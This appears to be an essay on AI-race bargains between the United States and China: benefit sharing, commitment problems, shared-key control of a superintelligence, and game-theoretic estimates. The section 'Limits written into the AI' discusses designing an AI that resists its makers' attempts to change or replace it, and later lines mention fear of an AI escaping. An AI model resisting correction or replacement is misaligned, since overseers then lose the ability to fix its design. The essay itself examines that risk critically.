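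In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen considers a bargain in which China would stop its most dangerous AI projects. In return, the United States might offer money, cures for diseases, access to its best models, a say in decisions about those models, or help with defence. Justen distinguishes sharing benefits, which leaves the balance of power roughly as it was, from sharing power, which changes it. He suspects that benefits alone would not persuade China to give up its own advanced AI, because the United States could keep the technology, break the deal and leave China with nothing.

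The two sides could enforce such a bargain in several ways before the race ends. Inspectors could check that both were complying, and each side could deposit money with a third party and lose it if it cheated. Justen also suggests small, reversible steps, such as China halting its AI programme without dismantling it, so that it could start again if America broke its word. After an American victory, it would be too late for China to restart, and losing a deposit would hardly matter to America once it had a superintelligence.

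One solution is for the leader to share the benefits of AI before it wins. America could cut off China's access to a model over the internet at any time, but it could never take back the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, once China had them. However, benefits that the leader can't take back would often help its rival to race. For example, China could use the weights to build its own superintelligence.

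Gifts that protect people without helping to build AI look more promising, such as vaccines, sensors that detect new germs, or software that finds flaws in power stations before hackers do. Even defensive or civilian technology can cause harm, though. Missile defences might upset nuclear deterrence, and Justen notes that the American "Atoms for Peace" programme, which shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s, may have helped nuclear weapons to spread.

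### Deals made while the winner is unknown

A state has good reason to agree to share while it might still lose, but not once it has won. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* therefore considers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to divide future resources, made as a form of insurance while neither knows which of them will dominate.

Suppose two rivals are equally likely to win a race, and both expect the winner to end up with 60% of world output and the loser with 1%. If each values every doubling of its income equally, either would swap this gamble for any guaranteed share above about 7.7%. An even split of the combined 61% would give each of them 30.5%, so both would accept a wide range of deals. But if each is 90% sure that it will win, each will insist on about 40%, and together they will demand more than the 61% available.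 Overconfidence could therefore prevent a deal, and so could waiting until one side had a clear lead.

The two governments could also agree on what a superintelligence may be used for. They might readily accept cancer research and cheap energy, but find it harder to agree on surveillance or on basic physics, which could lead to new weapons. To enforce the rules, each government could hold a key, and the system would run only with both, just as American nuclear weapons need a code before anyone can arm them. This would restrain the winner only while the shared system was the most powerful one. If the winner secretly built another that ran without the loser's key, the loser might find out too late to respond.

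Forethought mentions two other ways to enforce such a deal after victory: third parties, and AI that helps a state to bind itself. Of the two, only AI remains an option if the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, because no third party would then be powerful enough to punish the winner.

### Limits written into the AI

Delaney suggests that the United States could write a limit into the specifications for its AI models' behavior. The AI would have to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and also block any attempt to build a new AI without this limit. If a future president ordered the conquest of China, the AI would disobey. Unlike a treaty, this safeguard doesn't depend on anyone being strong enough to punish the winner.

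This depends on China being able to check the model, because the model might not follow its specification. Chinese experts would need to examine the model and its training, which would give them a good opportunity to steal it. They would also have to be sure that America had no second model elsewhere. And somebody would have to decide what counts as overthrowing a government. Sending tanks into Beijing clearly does, but the Communist Party might say the same about spreading uncensored news in Mandarin.

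The rule against replacement is the more worrying part. Without it, the winner could retrain the AI and then invade, but the rule would also make the AI resist its own makers whenever they tried to change the limit, so they might be unable to correct a mistake in its design. The limit would make defeat milder by giving up some human control, which could also make a disaster more likely. Delaney thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint, and it would have a good safety reason for this as well as a selfish one.

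### Whether a winner would keep its word

All these proposals depend on a promise that must be kept just when nobody can enforce it. This is an old problem in international relations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* cites the field's standard view that nations struggle to avoid conflict indefinitely mainly because they can't reliably commit to peace, even when they would all prefer it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists only "soft" commitments to share benefits, on the grounds that hard ones are probably technically infeasible.

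A soft promise may still be worth making, because the loser doesn't have to be certain that the winner will keep it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal rivals with C at 1 can agree to a mutual pause once they expect W to be below about 0.77. A promise that would cut W from 1 to 0.7 achieves this only if they think the winner is at least 76% likely to keep it. If the promise would cut W to 0.5, a 46% chance is enough. A generous promise can therefore make a pause possible even when a modest promise that the rivals trust more would not.

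Beijing would have some grounds for putting the chance that high. If keeping the promise cost the winner only 1% or 2% of a vastly larger economy, breaking it would gain the winner little. American officials who had spent years building the institutions to pay the money might also want to use them. Justen recommends that Washington start making and keeping smaller promises about AI now, to build a reputation. But a good record from years when breaking promises had serious consequences is limited evidence of what Washington would do once there were none. A new president could also abandon what a previous one agreed.

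The problem may start before anyone has won. Justen points out that other states may refuse to make any deal if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that America will soon be able to break its promises without consequences. A long intelligence recursion might give governments time to negotiate but leave them with nothing they could credibly offer.

### When a state fears subordination more than poverty

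Payments from the winner do little for a losing government that cares mainly about its position relative to its rival. The earlier example of hundredfold growth compared a citizen who cared only about national income with a government that also cared about its income relative to its rival's. The table shows how their loss ratios change if the winner gives the loser some of its share.

| Loser's share of world output | Winner's share | Citizen's loss ratio | Government's loss ratio |
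|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 56% | 3.2 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 51% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 46% | 8.0 | 2.3 |

The citizen needs only about 1.4% of world output to reach the threshold of 1.75 used earlier, but the government needs about 12%. A large enough share can therefore influence even a government preoccupied with power. But with 12% of such an economy, the loser could afford a formidable army. Justen similarly says that very lucrative, irrevocable payments start to look like sharing power.

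The winner may be unwilling to share on this scale, and a share would make the loser more secure only if the winner could not take it back. A government like this might value a promise not to interfere more than a promise to pay. Justen's list includes assurances about the treatment of particular people, such as a rival's party leaders. America would give up almost nothing by offering these. They could matter more than a tenfold rise in China's income to a Party leader who expects to die in prison after an American victory, although he would have to trust people who had called him a tyrant for years.

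### Whether reassurance weakens deterrence

Under mutual assured AI malfunction, the leader is restrained partly by its rival's fear of defeat, which gives the rival a reason to attack. A rival that expected the leader to treat it well would have less reason to do so. That would make war less likely, but it would also let the leader race with less fear of attack. Delaney lists measures to reassure China among policies for people who would rather America race than rely on mutual sabotage.

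He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power at 70%. If reassurance halved that, his estimate of the overall chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay AI would fall from about 25% to about 13%. The real fall would probably be smaller, because the 70% includes China's fear that an American AI will escape, which no promise to share the winnings would calm.

However, a reassured laggard competes less fiercely, which can restrain the leader. Suppose the leader has a loss ratio of only 0.5 and would win nine times out of ten if both sides made the same choice. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that it will race if the laggard races and pause if the laggard pauses. A laggard with a loss ratio of 2 will race whatever the leader does, so both race. If reassurance raises the laggard's ratio to 5, it will pause as long as the leader does, and a mutual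 pause becomes possible.

The model leaves out sabotage, so it can't show which effect is larger. That depends largely on why the leader is racing. If it is mostly afraid of being overtaken, a calmer rival should help it slow down. But if it wants to dominate and is held back only by fear of attack, reassuring the rival removes that restraint. The leader could reduce this danger by making its offer conditional on a pause that both sides can verify. China would then have no reason to feel reassured while America was still racing.

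### Why it may look like surrender

Washington needs to persuade Beijing that an American victory would be bearable for China, and Beijing needs to do the reverse. Neither government has to describe its own defeat as tolerable. An American politician who did so would soon be attacked for it in an opponent's advertisement, and a Chinese leader would probably face worse consequences than losing an election. Each leader can instead talk about their own country's generosity, which is easier on national pride.

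Each side still has to believe the other, and hawks will call that naive. Delaney notes that backing down in the face of sabotage might look weak even if it were rational, but that a government could say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. A government could justify an agreement to share in the same way. Large payments to a rival would be harder to explain because they resemble tribute.

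Offers of this kind can also backfire abroad. Justen warns that if states expect rewards for slowing down, they may speed up first to have more to bargain with. A generous offer might also convince the other side that AI is even more valuable than it thought. And if the best offers go to the states that fear defeat most, every government has a reason to exaggerate its fear. Doing so would make it harder for its own officials to accept a compromise later.

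### How much of the race is about the prize

Even perfectly credible sharing would leave some reasons to race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan uses the three-company model described earlier to separate two of them. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning the commercial prize. Each company also counts only a third of the extra danger its research creates, because its rivals bear the rest.

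In the main scenario, with 5% of computing power spent on safety research, racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 6% at the best joint pace. If speed no longer affects who wins the prize, the chance falls to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. If each company instead counts all the danger it creates but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33%. Competition for the prize then accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other, so removing either one helps a great deal, and the credit depends on which goes first. Gan also repeats the exercise with a less dangerous technology:

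| Part of the gap that the prize explains | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance of catastrophe when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Gan removes the prize first | 91% | 69% |
| Gan removes the prize second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

Sharing would usually shrink the prize rather than eliminate it. In Gan's model, cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter lowers the share of computing power that companies devote to capability research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. That is a big improvement, but less than two-fifths of what full coordination would achieve.

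These percentages are only a rough guide to rivalry between states. Gan assumed that racing companies would spend half of their computing power on capability research, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model matched that assumption. This partly built in a large role for the prize. The prize is also commercial, and a government may care much more about a rival's army than a company cares about a rival's sales, which would make the prize more important for states.

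Gan finds that both forces would disappear if every company published its capability research at once, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own discoveries. The companies would then slow to the coordinated pace. For the United States and China, the equivalent would be a joint project or a complete exchange of research. This is what Justen means by sharing power, and it would make defeat impossible, not just milder. Either arrangement would require far more trust than a promise of money, and the model leaves out other countries that might use the published research to join the race.

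Sharing the gains fairly would also not remove a government's distrust of the other side's engineers. In the earlier example, a government trusts its own AGI more than its rival's (80% against 70%) and counts disaster as a loss of 10. Even if the winner had to give away half the gains, this government would still prefer to deploy first, however little the AGI was worth. Exchanging safety research would slow this government down more than offering it a larger share of the money.
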